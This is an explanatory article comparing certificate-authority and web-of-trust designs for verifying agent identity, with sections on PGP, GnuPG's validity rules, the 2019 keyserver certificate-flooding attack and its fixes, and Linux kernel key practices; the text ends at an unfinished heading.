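# Web-of-trust and certificate-authority designs for verifying the identity of agents without a central registry

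## Keys, certificates and what it means for an agent to stay the same

Computers usually recognise one another across an open network by public-key authentication. Each party signs data with a secret number, the private key, and publishes a related number, the public key, which others use to check the signatures. A public key does not identify its owner, so someone has to establish whose it is. There are two long-standing rival designs for doing this. In one, organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) vouch for keys on everyone's behalf. In the other, the web of trust, key holders vouch for one another's keys.

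Web-of-trust and certificate-authority designs were developed for people and web servers. They fit less easily with agents, which are programs that act on a network for someone or for themselves. Most recent agents run on a language model, and much of what distinguishes one from another is stored in files that an operator can copy, restore from a backup or move to another machine. Anyone who deals with an agent therefore needs to know both whose key it uses and whether it is the same agent that used the key last month.

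### An exchange between strangers

Suppose a publisher runs an agent that buys translations. It finds an offer from a translator agent that belongs to a firm called Harbour, and the two have never dealt with each other. The translator has generated a key pair, with a private key that makes signatures and a public key that lets anyone check them. It sends the public key with its offer. The buyer replies with a random number that it has never used before, and the translator signs that number together with the offer so that an eavesdropper can't replay an old signature.

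The translator computes a signature σ = Sign(sk, m) from its private key sk and the message m. The buyer then uses the public key pk to compute Verify(pk, m, σ), which returns valid or invalid. Most schemes first reduce the message to a short, fixed-length digest. The algorithms approved in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's signature standard, are designed to prevent anyone without the private key from producing a valid signature on a new message.

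The buyer can conclude from a valid result that some holder of sk signed this offer, but not that the holder is Harbour. NIST warns that if a verifier has no assurance of who owns a key pair, forging a signature is reduced to falsely claiming an identity. For example, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a letter and attribute it to the President of the United States.

A certificate addresses this gap with a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder. According to *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1997), Loren Kohnfelder first used the word in this sense in 1978. Harbour's translator might present a certificate that contains its name, its public key, the issuer's name, a serial number and a period of validity, all signed by the issuer. Before signing, a careful issuer checks that the applicant is entitled to the name and holds the private key. If an issuer doesn't check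 for the private key, a cheat can attach his own name to someone else's public key and then claim that person's signed messages as his own.

The buyer needs the issuer's public key to check the issuer's signature, and must then establish that this key is genuine too. Another certificate may confirm the issuer's key, and a third may confirm the key behind that one, but the chain has to end at a trust anchor, a key that the buyer accepts without further proof. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (2010), from the internet standards body IETF, adds that a trust anchor comes with data limiting the kinds of information for which it is authoritative. The buyer is the relying party, which checks the certificate and acts on the result. Few relying parties choose their anchors by hand, as browsers and operating systems come with a list installed.

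A signature that was mathematically valid once stays valid for ever, so certificates need another way to stop being accepted. The simplest is an expiry date, after which relying parties reject the certificate. If the key is compromised earlier, for example because a thief has copied it, the issuer can revoke the certificate by announcing that nobody should accept it any longer. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the standard for certificates on the internet, makes CAs responsible for indicating revocation status, either in signed lists or through an online service. Revocation protects only the relying parties that receive the announcement, and on the web many have not.

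Key rotation replaces an agent's key but keeps its identity. Harbour can ask the issuer for a new certificate under the old name, or the translator can use its old private key to sign a statement naming its new public key. The second method requires no issuer, but a thief who has the old key can sign the same kind of statement for his own key.

### Authorities and introducers

Under the CA design, the buyer and everyone like it accept the same set of authorities, and Harbour proves its identity to one of them. Under the web of trust, any key holder may certify any other. Each user chooses whose certifications to accept, and those key holders are called the user's introducers. If the publisher accepts certifications from a printer it has worked with for years, and the printer has certified Harbour's key, the buyer can verify that key without a certificate authority.

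| | Certificate authority | Web of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Where verification starts | A list of CAs, usually the same for all users of a product | The user's own key and chosen introducers |
| What a newcomer needs | One CA's approval | An introducer whom the other party already accepts |
| Who withdraws a certification | The CA that issued it | The introducer who made it; owners can also revoke their own keys |
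| Reach of one careless certifier | Every relying party that accepts the CA | Users who chose that introducer |

The table suggests that CAs are more convenient than a web of trust but expose users to wider damage. A CA certificate gets a stranger accepted almost everywhere at once, but it does the same for an impostor who has deceived a CA. In a web of trust, the damage from an impostor stays local, but two strangers may have no introducer in common, and every user has to judge which others certify keys carefully.

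Ellison questioned the common assumption that a certificate must tie a key to a globally unique name, and through that name to a person. His working group at the IETF concluded that such a name is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. The buyer, for example, has little use for the name "Harbour" itself. It needs to know whether this key belongs to the translator that did good work for other publishers, and a reference from one of those publishers that identifies the translator by its key would be enough. But relying less on names makes security depend more on the key staying with the same agent.

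### What "no central registry" rules out

"Without a central registry" means that an agent does not need any single body's permission to acquire or keep an identity. A few competing certificate authorities (CAs) fit this description, since a relying party can drop one and still accept the rest. So does a shared ledger, which is a list of entries that many independent machines maintain together. The domain name system is a harder case because anyone may publish a key under a domain they control, but the domain itself comes from a hierarchy with one root.

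W3C (2022), the consortium that sets standards for the web, announced decentralised identifiers (DIDs) as an official standard that requires no centralised registry. A DID is a string in three parts, such as did:example:123, the middle part of which names a method for looking it up. It resolves to a document that lists the holder's current public keys. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), the draft of the next version, lets these documents sit on ledgers, on peer-to-peer networks or in "databases of any kind", and even allows DIDs built on centralised systems. Whoever can change the document is the DID's controller. Each method must specify how a controller updates the document or state that updates are impossible, so only some DIDs survive key rotation. Those made with the did:key method do not, because it derives the whole identifier from one key.

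A verifiable credential is a signed claim about the holder of an identifier, which the holder can show to others. One example in the draft is a residence card from the "Government of Utopia", which contains the issuer's DID, the holder's name and date of birth, a validity period of about a year and the issuer's signature. A marketplace could issue Harbour's translator a credential in the same format, certifying 400 completed jobs. The buyer would still need a reason to accept the marketplace's key, so credentials do not remove the need for trust anchors.

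DIDs look like gibberish, and an old conjecture in the design of naming systems explains why. The programmer who signs himself Zooko set it out in an essay, and others later called it Zooko's triangle. Zooko (2001), in *Names*, doubted that any system of names could have three properties together:

- It is distributed, so that no central authority controls it.
- It is secure, so that an attacker cannot force a lookup to return a wrong value, where a general policy on who owns which name determines what counts as wrong.
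- People can read and use the names.

Zooko based his reasoning on names that anyone can check unaided. If a name is the hash of a public key (a short digest that in practice no other key will match), a user who has both can compute the hash to confirm that they belong together. Such names are long random strings. A readable name such as "Harbour" has no mathematical tie to any key, so someone has to decide who owns it. The domain name system gives up distribution to keep names readable, while DIDs give up readability. Zooko conceded that he had not proved that names can't be checkable, readable and distributed all at once, and he invited counterexamples.

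Ledgers like Bitcoin's are the best-known candidate. Participants keep a single list of names and keys, adding a line takes computing power, and nobody accepts a later line for a name already taken. The names are readable, no office assigns them, and a thief would need more computing power than the rest of the network to steal one. But a newcomer still has to get the true list from someone honest, and a single list that everyone relies on is arguably a central authority that decides by majority.

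Finch (2012) denies that the triangle's corners are independent. Finch argues that a centralised system is insecure too, because a central authority can break the link between name and holder by giving the name to someone else. Under Zooko's definition, reassignment is not an attack if the ownership policy permits it, but Harbour's clients would still end up at the wrong agent.

The Spritely Institute's *Petnames* describes how software can soften the trade-off by layering private nicknames over the random strings, much like a telephone's address book. The loss of readability matters little between agents, since an agent handles a long identifier as easily as a short one. It matters more at the first step, when a person tells an agent to "hire Harbour's translator" and something has to turn those words into a key. Sporny and colleagues leave that step outside their specification.

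### Spawn, copy, reset, migrate

So far the translator has had a key and has not changed. Suppose it also has a memory file, with its clients' preferences and its open jobs, and a good reputation from two years of favourable reviews. The key and the memory are files on Harbour's server. Other parties keep the reviews in their own records, filed under the public key, so anyone who can sign with the private key can use the reputation. Harbour can do four things to the agent.

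Spawning means starting a new agent from an old one. Harbour, for example, sets up a specialist in legal texts with the same code but its own key. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, call this descent or forking and treat it as the start of a new identity. The new agent does not automatically inherit its parent's reviews, although the parent can sign a recommendation for it.

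Copying an agent means running the same state twice. When demand rises, Harbour duplicates the translator's directory on a second server. Both processes have the same key and identifier, and the same memory up to the moment of duplication, and either can use the translator's reviews to win work. Their memories then diverge, so one may accept an exclusive contract that the other has no record of.

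A reset returns an agent to an earlier state. After a fault on Thursday, Harbour restores Monday's backup. The agent's key still works and its reviews still stand, but it no longer remembers the job it accepted on Tuesday, while the client still holds the signed acceptance. If the agent had rotated its key on Wednesday, the backup would also bring back the retired key.

An agent's runtime is the model, orchestration software and machine that execute it at a given time. An agent migrates when it continues from the same state in another runtime, as Harbour does when it switches to a newer model on a rented server. Zhao and Zhao consider it the same agent if its identity record, memory and code carry over with a traceable history, and if at most one instance has the authority to continue acting as that agent. The last condition matters because if the old process keeps running, the agent has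 been copied rather than moved.

A client wants continuity of identity, meaning verifiable grounds for treating the agent it meets today as the successor of the one it met before. Behaviour is a poor guide to this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung note in *AI Identity* (2026) that a model can respond differently to the same input, so a change in behaviour proves little, and a faithful copy would behave like the original. A stable identifier is also a poor guide. Sporny and colleagues give the example of a sole trader who incorporates the business and keeps using its old DID. The owner sees no change, but the tax authority sees a different legal entity. They conclude that a persistent DID guarantees neither the same subject nor the same controller.

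### Why nobody can tell two holders of one key apart

If processes A and B both hold a copy of the secret key sk, no certificate can show the buyer which of them signed a message. The function Verify takes only the public key, the message and the signature as inputs, so its result does not depend on which process ran Sign. Either process can produce a valid signature for any message the buyer chooses, including a fresh random number. Under some schemes, the two signatures are identical bit for bit. Others, such as the common form of the elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA, mix a new random number into each signature, but A and B draw that number in the same way, so it does not help the buyer tell them apart.

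Better certification does not distinguish A from B, because a certificate from a strict CA, a hundred endorsements in a web of trust and an entry on a ledger are all statements about pk, and both agents can present them. NIST defines the owner of a key pair as the entity authorised to use the private key, but authorisation depends on people and their arrangements, which cannot be determined from a signature. Sporny and colleagues make the same point about theft: no one can tell from cryptography alone whether a bad actor holds a copy of the key while the rightful controller still uses it.

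Theft and deliberate copying call for different remedies. After a theft, the owner can revoke the key and start again with a new one. If Harbour made the copy, both processes have an equal claim, and revoking the key disables both because revocation cannot single out one of several holders.

Large websites run the same key on many servers, and visitors have no reason to care which one replies, because one company is responsible for them all and they use the same records. Similarly, Harbour's clients might not care which of two translators replied if both shared one up-to-date memory. A shared key becomes a problem when a relying party counts on there being only one agent, for instance because the agent has a single budget, one vote or an exclusive contract. In the opposite case, called a Sybil attack, one party creates many keys and passes for many agents.

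Since the signature check cannot distinguish A from B, any solution has to change who holds the key or use information from elsewhere. One way is to give each copy its own key, with a certificate that links it to Harbour. Clients can then address, review and revoke each copy separately. This works only if whoever makes the copy acts in good faith, since a thief has no reason to request a new key.

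An outside party can also allow only one holder to act. In the technique called fencing, Zhao and Zhao number each successive period of authority, and a participating service refuses any instance that presents an old number. A and B still produce equally valid signatures, and the service decides between them by checking its own record of the current number.

The agent can also publish its history as a sequence of signed entries, each containing a hash of the one before. If A and B both extend the sequence, they will produce two different entries for the same position, signed with the same key. Anyone who sees both entries has proof of a conflict but cannot tell from them which branch to follow. A client who sees only one branch will not notice the conflict.

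The remaining way is to make the key impossible to copy. A security chip can generate a private key and sign with it without ever releasing it, so someone who copies the translator's directory does not get the key. Otsuka and colleagues argue that without such a tie to hardware, nobody can enforce a limit of one running instance. Clients then need evidence that the key is inside a chip and that the right software is using it. Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what it runs, is meant to provide that evidence. Tying the key to a chip also makes migration harder, because the key cannot move to a new machine with the memory file.

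## The PGP web of trust and the 2019 keyserver attack

The best-documented web of trust grew up around Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting and signing email that the American programmer Philip Zimmermann first released in 1991. Version 2.0, released in September 1992, included the web of trust. Zimmermann's *PGP User's Guide, Volume II* (1992), part of that version's manual, lists settings for how many introducers a key needs and how long a chain of introducers may be.

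The 1994 revision of the companion volume, *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, describes the attack that introducers protect users against. An intruder, Charlie, replaces Alice's public key on an electronic bulletin board with his own key under her name. He can then read messages meant for Alice, re-encrypt them with her real key and send them on, so nobody notices. The attack fails if users accept Alice's key only when it is signed by a mutual friend whose key they already have, because Charlie can't forge that signature.

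Zimmermann thought that certificate authorities suited large, centrally controlled institutions, whereas PGP was "for people who prefer to pack their own parachutes." He expected these people to do better by introducing their friends. Each person would collect signatures on their own key from various introducers, hoping that any stranger would accept at least one or two of the signatures.

### Genuine keys and careful introducers

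PGP distinguishes between whether a key belongs to the person named on it and whether that person is careful enough for the user to accept their signatures on other people's keys. The program can work out whether a key is genuine, but only after the user has rated the people who signed it. Zimmermann's version offered four ratings: unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted and completely trusted.

The judgements have to be separate because someone can own a genuine key and still sign any key that a stranger emails to them. Zimmermann wanted the rating to reflect competence as well as honesty. He gave the example of a friend whom he trusted not to lie, but who was gullible and believed the President. Trusting the friend did not mean that Zimmermann should believe the President too. Similarly, a user who accepts Alice's signatures does not have to accept Charlie's just because Alice does.

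Zimmermann also set a higher standard for signing a key than for using one. People can use a key if an accepted introducer has signed it, but they should sign it only if they know first-hand who owns it, preferably because the owner gave it to them. The signature certifies only who owns the key, so Zimmermann remarked that there was no harm in signing a sociopath's key, provided it really belonged to the sociopath. If a printer signs the key of Harbour, the translation firm from the earlier example, the publisher learns whose key it is but not whether Harbour translates well.

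PGP keeps each user's ratings of other people's carefulness on that user's own computer and leaves them out of exported keys, because Zimmermann considered them confidential. This spares users some embarrassment, but newcomers cannot look up which introducers others consider careful.

### GnuPG's default rule on a small keyring

PGP's formats later became an open standard called OpenPGP, and GnuPG is a widely used free program that implements it. A public key travels in a file together with its owner's names and email addresses and the signatures that other people have made on it. By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if it meets both of these conditions:

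- It has a signature from the user's own key, from one fully trusted introducer, or from three marginally trusted introducers.
- The chain of signatures from the user's own key to this one has at most five steps.

An introducer's signature counts only if the introducer's own key is valid. If the user has not signed a key directly, GnuPG accepts it when it is at most five steps from the user's key and has valid signatures from either at least one fully trusted introducer or at least three marginally trusted ones.

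Suppose the publisher has met its printer and three booksellers, Ana, Ben and Cho, and has signed all four keys. It considers the printer very careful and the booksellers fairly careful. It has also downloaded four keys belonging to firms it has never met.

| Key | Signatures on the key | Publisher's rating of the holder as an introducer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | Publisher | Full | Valid, 1 step |
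| Ana, Ben, Cho | Publisher (on each) | Marginal | Valid, 1 step |
| Harbour | Printer | None | Valid, 2 steps |
| Delta | Ana, Ben, Cho | None | Valid, 2 steps |
| Elm | Ana, Ben | None | Not valid |
| Fenwick | Harbour | None | Not valid |

Elm's key fails because it has two marginal signatures and needs three. It would have passed under the 1994 version of PGP, which by default counted two marginal signatures as equal to one full one. Fenwick's key fails because the publisher has never said that it accepts Harbour as an introducer, even though an unbroken chain of signatures leads from the publisher through the printer and Harbour to Fenwick. If the publisher gives Harbour full trust, Fenwick's key becomes valid at three steps. The chain could continue up to five steps, but a key at the sixth would fail even if the publisher fully trusted everyone before it.

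Ten thousand signatures from unknown keys would not help Elm, since none counts towards *f* or *m*. This protects the publisher against floods of fake identities as long as it doesn't assign trust ratings indiscriminately. In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, Jägenstedt (2013) considered giving every key in the world marginal trust and raising the number of signatures required. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, an OpenPGP developer, objected that one person can hold many keys.

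The rule works only for people who keep their ratings up to date. According to GnuPG's own wiki, most people don't want to do this work. For users who skip it, GnuPG verifies only the keys they have signed directly, so the web of trust is of no use to them.

### The web as it stood in December 2009

Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, measured how far the web reached in practice. They downloaded a December 2009 snapshot of the public keyservers, the directories where people publish their keys. It contained about 2.7 million keys, of which some 417,000 had expired and 100,000 had been revoked by their owners. Only 325,410 keys were valid and had either signed another key or received a signature, so about seven in eight published keys were not part of the web.

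The researchers then looked for groups in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. The largest had 44,952 members, or 14% of the web, and most of the rest had fewer than 100. Members of the largest group could also trace chains to about 92,000 keys outside it. People outside could verify far fewer keys, but exchanging signatures with just one member would have brought them in. Many never took this last step. The German publisher Heise ran a certificate authority that had signed 23,813 PGP keys, but only 2,578 of these were in the largest group.

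Membership did not guarantee a chain short enough for GnuPG, which allows at most five steps. The average distance between two members was 6.07 steps. The best-placed key could reach 40,100 others within five steps, and three quarters of the keys could reach 30,500 or fewer. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that about 40,000 of the 45,000 keys are reachable under GnuPG's restrictions, but this describes only the best case.

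Even these figures are upper limits, because introducer ratings are private. The graph contains an edge from Harbour to Fenwick whether or not anyone accepts Harbour as an introducer, so it does not show which chains of signatures a user would accept. It also shows keys rather than people. Most members had only one or two signatures from others in the group, too few to meet the requirement for three marginal introducers, so anyone verifying such a key needed an introducer they fully trusted.

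The signatures seemed to follow real acquaintance to some extent. Ulrich and colleagues divided the group into communities and found that around half consisted largely of addresses under a single top-level domain, such as a country's. They also looked for traces of key-signing parties, where people meet to check each other's identities. Using one algorithm, they estimated that the signatures in about 40% of communities dated from within a month of one another, but using another, they estimated 12 to 14%. They consider these findings tentative.

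They also tested how well the group would survive losing members, by removing keys at random to imitate expiry and revocation, and then by removing keys starting with the best-connected. The last column of the table comes from subtracting their figures.

| Keys removed | Largest group afterwards | Remaining keys cut off from it |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 at random | About 22,500 | About 8,500 |
| 25,000 at random | About 11,200 | About 8,700 |
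| The 240 best connected | About 40,000 | About 4,700 |
| About 5,000 best connected | About 22,500 | About 17,500 |
| About 7,500 best connected | About 5,000 | About 32,500 |
| The three certificate authorities | 42,455 | About 2,500 |

Ulrich and colleagues call the web very robust. It did not depend on a few hubs, and it would have survived the loss of all three certificate authorities. But removing a well-chosen sixth of the keys would have cut off most of the rest. Other people could also lose their path to an owner with only one signature when the introducer's key expired, even if the group as a whole stayed well connected.

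In 2019 attackers made keys unusable by adding large numbers of signatures to them. The researchers had thought a targeted attack was unlikely because the keyservers never deleted anything, so nobody could make a key disappear.

### Revoking a key and moving to a new one

The owner of a PGP key revokes it with a revocation certificate, a short statement signed with the private key being revoked. Anyone who has the public key can check the certificate. An owner who has lost the private key can no longer make one, so careful owners make it in advance and store it away from their computer. A thief who has copied the private key can also make a certificate, but using it would only make the stolen copy useless.

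Introducers can also withdraw a single signature, for instance if they discover that they signed an impostor's key. Robert J. Hansen, who maintained GnuPG's FAQ, explained in a June 2019 statement that the original signature stays on the key file and the introducer adds a second one to show that the first should be disregarded.

The owner or introducer uploads either kind of revocation to a keyserver, and other users' software finds it when it next refreshes its copy of the key. Zimmermann advised anyone whose key had been compromised to tell all interested parties quickly, and added "good luck" in brackets.

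Owners also replace keys that nobody has stolen, for example because the algorithm has aged. The new key starts without the old key's signatures from introducers or any reputation it has built up over the years. In *Questions about web of trust, new keys*, Hansen (2026) describes two ways to connect the keys. The owner can sign the new key with the old one, as Hansen did before he revoked his own old key in January 2017. The owner can also sign messages with both keys for a while, so that readers come to associate them with the same person.

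Under the default rule, GnuPG usually doesn't accept a new key automatically just because the owner's old key has signed it. If Harbour replaces its key this way, the publisher's copy of GnuPG will not accept the new key, for the same reason that it rejected Fenwick's. Harbour's old key is valid, but Harbour is not one of the publisher's introducers. The publisher could give Harbour full trust, but would then accept Harbour's signatures on anybody's key. Otherwise the publisher has to notice the signature, decide that it is convincing and sign the new key by hand.

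The timing of the revocation also matters. According to Ulrich and colleagues, revoking a key invalidates every path through it. So clients who hear of the change only after Harbour has revoked its old key can no longer rely on GnuPG to follow the link, although they can still read the old signature and judge for themselves.

A PGP key usually consists of a primary key, which carries the signatures of introducers, and subkeys for everyday work. The owner can replace a subkey without creating a new identity, because the primary key and its signatures stay the same. Werner Koch, GnuPG's principal author, also recommends extending a key's expiry date rather than letting the key expire in *Questions about web of trust, new keys* (2026). He notes that this does not help when introducers have put expiry dates on their own signatures, because they then have to sign again.

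### Why the keyservers accepted everything

Hansen, who took part in the early discussions about keyservers, recalls that in the early 1990s their designers feared repressive governments would force a keyserver's operator to replace someone's key with a false one. They therefore decided that servers could add information but never delete it. Servers around the world regularly compared their directories, and if one had lost a key or a signature, it got it back from the others.

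Most of the network came to run SKS (Synchronizing Key Server), which Yaron Minsky wrote as a proof of concept for his doctoral research. Anyone could upload a key or add a signature to someone else's without logging in or getting the owner's consent. The people who downloaded the signatures had to judge them for themselves. This design was consistent with Zimmermann's idea that users should decide whom to believe, but it also let anyone store data that nobody could remove.

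Complaints started long before the attack. Hansen's *SKS Keyserver Network Attack* describes how Peter Pramberger, an operator in the European Union, shut down his server in 2010 after a user took legal action to have an email address deleted. EU privacy rules gave the user the right to have it deleted, but the software could not delete it. In January 2018, someone on a public mailing list proposed that all GnuPG users add "funny things" to one person's key to see how many signatures it could handle. Tools for doing this had been available for years.

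The network was hard to repair. SKS was written in OCaml, which few of the volunteers knew, and built around an algorithm that was the subject of a doctoral thesis. By 2019 nobody in the community felt qualified to overhaul it. Even if someone had overhauled it, every independent operator would have had to install the new version. The lack of a central authority protected the servers against governments, but it also meant that nobody could impose a change on the whole network.

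### The flood of June 2019

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers added tens of thousands of worthless signatures to the public keys of Hansen and Gillmor. OpenPGP developers call a key file with its names and signatures a certificate, so the attack became known as certificate flooding or certificate poisoning.

The attack took very little skill. Wolf and Ortega-Arjona (2024), in *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network*, explain it with an attacker called Mallory and a victim called Bob. Mallory generates 10,000 throwaway keys, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes. She signs Bob's public key with each of them and uploads the result to any keyserver, and synchronisation spreads it to the rest. Each signature takes up about 500 bytes, so Bob's key grows from a few kilobytes to more than 5 megabytes. Bob can't remove the signatures.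 If he switches to a new key, he loses his genuine signatures too, and Mallory can repeat the attack.

Gillmor reported in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* (2019) that his key had about 55,000 new signatures, totaling 17 megabytes. Hansen's key had almost 150,000, roughly as many as the keyservers could handle. In an earlier incident, Koch's key had received only about 5,000.

The fake signatures slowed GnuPG so much that it was practically unusable, but they didn't make any false key look genuine. Nobody trusted the attackers' keys, so GnuPG's rule gave their signatures no weight, but GnuPG still had to process them. Checking Gillmor's signature on a software release normally takes much less than a second of computing time. When he measured it with his flooded key, it took 145 seconds. More often, GnuPG couldn't import his key from the keyservers at all.

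This also stopped revocations from arriving. A revocation certificate travels in the same file as the key and its other signatures. If GnuPG fails to import the file, it keeps using its old copy of the key, even if the owner has since revoked the key or replaced a subkey. A thief could therefore have flooded a stolen key to keep people who already had it from finding out that it had been revoked. There is no evidence that anybody did this in 2019. Refreshing keys regularly had been good practice, but Hansen now advised users to stop fetching anything from the SKS network.

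Hansen (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, worried less about experts than about people who depended on others to set up their software. He expected the Linux kernel's developers to cope because they were technically skilled and in close contact, but users who checked for news once a year might not find out what had broken their system. A few months earlier, he had written a guide for dissidents in Venezuela and told them to check his signature before relying on it. Anyone who now followed that advice was very likely to download his flooded key.

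Wolf and Ortega-Arjona note that few attacks on keys in use are on record, so the direct damage was limited. In the comments on Hansen's account of the consequences, lukateras defended the attackers, arguing that the maintainers had known about the weakness for a decade and would not have fixed it without public pressure. Other commenters replied that the people harmed had no part in the neglect.

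### Repairs and what they cost

The keyserver keys.openpgp.org, which had opened earlier that June with software called Hagrid, already offered one fix. It publishes a name and email address only after the owner confirms the address. Without that confirmation, it can still distribute the key itself, along with any revocations and new subkeys. At launch it did not distribute third-party signatures, so nobody could use them to flood a key.

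This restored a channel for revocations, but the new server didn't carry the web of trust. At first, GnuPG also could not properly import keys that came without a name. Gillmor had written a fix for an experimental version of the Debian operating system, but GnuPG itself had not adopted it. Keys.openpgp.org also does not synchronise with other servers. Neal Walfield, one of Hagrid's developers, argued that a directory of confirmed addresses needs a central authority, although independent servers could share the rest of the data.

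GnuPG's developers made a similar choice in July 2019, when they announced that version 2.2.17 would ignore all third-party signatures on keys from keyservers unless users restored the old behaviour in a configuration file. anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) points out that this has the same limitation as switching to keys.openpgp.org. A publisher that downloaded Harbour's key for the first time would no longer receive the printer's signature with it and could not verify the key. Harbour would have to send the signature some other way. Schwartz (2019), in *[gnupg] 2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, reported that the change broke the program that Arch Linux users rely on to install software.

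Other methods distribute keys without keyservers. With Web Key Directory (WKD), owners publish their keys on a website under the domain of their email address and choose which signatures to include. A similar method, DANE, uses the domain name system. Both suit organisations that run their own domains, but a domain's operator can refuse to publish a key, and large email providers such as Gmail don't offer either service. Autocrypt instead places the sender's key in the header of each email, and the recipient's software accepts and stores the first key it receives. This works well between people who correspond regularly, but it gives a stranger no way to check whether the first key was genuine.

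Wolf and Ortega-Arjona tried to keep both the synchronising network and its third-party signatures. They built on a proposal by Gillmor that lets owners approve the signatures on their keys. Suppose Bob wants to sign Alice's key:

1. Bob downloads the key, compares its fingerprint (a short digest of the key) with the one Alice gave him in person, signs it and sends the result to Alice.
2. Alice recognises Bob's signature, signs a statement of approval and uploads both to a keyserver.
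3. The keyserver looks for an approval by Alice for every third-party signature and discards the signatures that lack one.
4. Other keyservers make the same check when they synchronise.

They tested the design on a network of five servers with 500 keys. They attacked five victims with 1,000 throwaway keys in about 100 seconds. On unmodified servers the victims' keys grew to almost 300 kilobytes, while the other keys stayed below five. On the modified servers no key grew abnormally. This result follows almost directly from the design, since a server that discards unapproved signatures can't accumulate them. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the change works with small alterations to existing servers and none to users' programs. It doesn't show how the design would perform at full scale, since the real attacks were up to a hundred times larger.

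The proposal is harder to introduce than to program. A server that applies the check has to stop synchronising with servers that don't, because they would keep sending back the signatures it had discarded. The network would therefore split unless all the servers switched together. Mallory could still fill Alice's mailbox with requests for approval, though Alice can delete those. Walfield warned the researchers of "death by kindness": few people use OpenPGP, fewer still take part in the web of trust, and an additional step might drive away too many of them.

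Requiring the owner's approval may also hinder revocation. Read literally, the rule applies to every signature Bob makes on Alice's key, including one that revokes his earlier signature. An impostor who had tricked Bob into signing a false key would have no reason to approve the revocation. A working system would need to exempt revocations without letting Mallory use the exemption for another flood.

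### Keyservers and their users in 2025 and 2026

The synchronising network survived, although Hansen had doubted that anyone could save it. Most of its servers now run Hockeypuck, a newer program, instead of the original SKS software. The keyserver operator Andrew Gallagher reports in pgpkeys.eu's *The State of the Keyservers in 2024* that all modern keyservers can delete keys on request, as EU privacy law requires. Each operator is legally independent, and Gallagher notes that no court has yet tested their grounds for processing personal data. By 2024, keys.openpgp.org offered limited support for third-party signatures.

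At the end of 2025, more than six years after the attack, the Hockeypuck keyservers, which best preserved the decentralised design, still did not let key owners refuse a signature. Hockeypuck 2.3 came out on 1 December, and a week later about half of the public Hockeypuck servers had installed it. According to pgpkeys.eu's *Keyserver Updates and Roadmap, December 2025* (2025), its developers planned to let owners restrict the distribution of third-party signatures in 2026 or 2027, and had similar plans for confirming email addresses and blocking spam.

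A draft standard for announcing replacement OpenPGP keys was closer to completion. Gallagher reported that its text was nearly finished and its format had been stable for some time. It needed two programs that could work with each other before it could become a standard. Programs that supported it could handle a change of key as a separate kind of statement, so Harbour's clients would not have to treat Harbour as an introducer.

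In January 2026 Steve Sawczyn asked on GnuPG's mailing list whether anyone still paid attention to the web of trust. He had lost all his old signatures when he moved to newer keys. Koch confirmed this and said it showed that the web of trust "does not really work" to its full extent in real life. GnuPG had dropped support for the oldest key formats and for signatures using the broken MD5 algorithm, and by default it no longer accepted those using the ageing SHA-1 algorithm. Introducers who had properly checked someone's identity in the 1990s would have to sign again, if they were still available.

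Hansen was more favourable. He considered the web of trust irrelevant to some users but irreplaceable for others, and mentioned software projects that sign each release's key with a master key. He thought its most common use was probably in companies that sign every employee's key and put it in a shared directory, so that colleagues' software accepts it automatically. Those employees use the web of trust's mechanism, but the company is their only introducer and acts as a certificate authority.

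## The Linux kernel's web of trust and its proposed replacement

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, still depend on a PGP web of trust. Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and leads its development, regularly merges changes that other maintainers have collected in their own copies of the source code. To check that each copy comes from the named maintainer, he needs that maintainer's genuine public key.

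### Re-establishing identities after the 2011 break-in

In 2011 attackers broke into the core systems of kernel.org, the site that distributes the kernel's source code. Its administrators then had to verify the identities of people who claimed to be developers and asked for their accounts back. Anvin (2011), in *kernel.org status*, asked developers to create new PGP keys and get other developers to sign them. Developers who were reasonably certain that their old key was uncompromised could use it to sign the new one. Everyone else was to revoke the old key. Anvin wanted developers to check each other's keys in person. He accepted a phone call only between people who knew each other well enough to testify in court about whom they had spoken to.

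Theodore Ts'o had certified Torvalds's key by phone. He had never seen Torvalds's government ID, but he recognised Torvalds's way of speaking. He also trusted the head of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that employs Torvalds, to have had Torvalds's papers checked as US law requires. Ts'o was far surer of Torvalds's identity than he would have been of a stranger's after a brief look at an official-looking ID at a conference.

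Adrian Bunk, who had left the project and wanted to return, asked whose signatures he needed for kernel.org to accept his key. Gleixner (2011), in *Re: kernel.org status*, replied that no signature would restore his standing, because a web of trust grows out of personal relationships and signatures only record them. Another developer objected that a web of trust is only supposed to connect a person with a key. Gleixner agreed that a signature from Torvalds would show with some certainty that the key was Bunk's, but said it would show nothing else and would not entitle Bunk to an account.

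Since the break-in, kernel.org's administrators have assumed that attackers could compromise any part of their infrastructure at any time. In *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, Ryabitsev therefore tells people to trust the developers and never the servers. Developers store the code in Git, which identifies each version by a hash of its contents and history. A maintainer who signs a version's label thus vouches for everything in that version, and Torvalds can safely fetch it from any server. Signatures on individual changes are less useful, because developers send most changes by email, and converting a change to an email removes its signature.

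This policy makes the developers' own computers a more attractive target. Ryabitsev advises developers to keep the key that certifies other people's keys on offline storage, with a paper copy somewhere like a bank vault. He advises keeping everyday signing keys on a smartcard, a portable security chip. The Linux Foundation gives maintainers a free USB version.

### A curated list of keys

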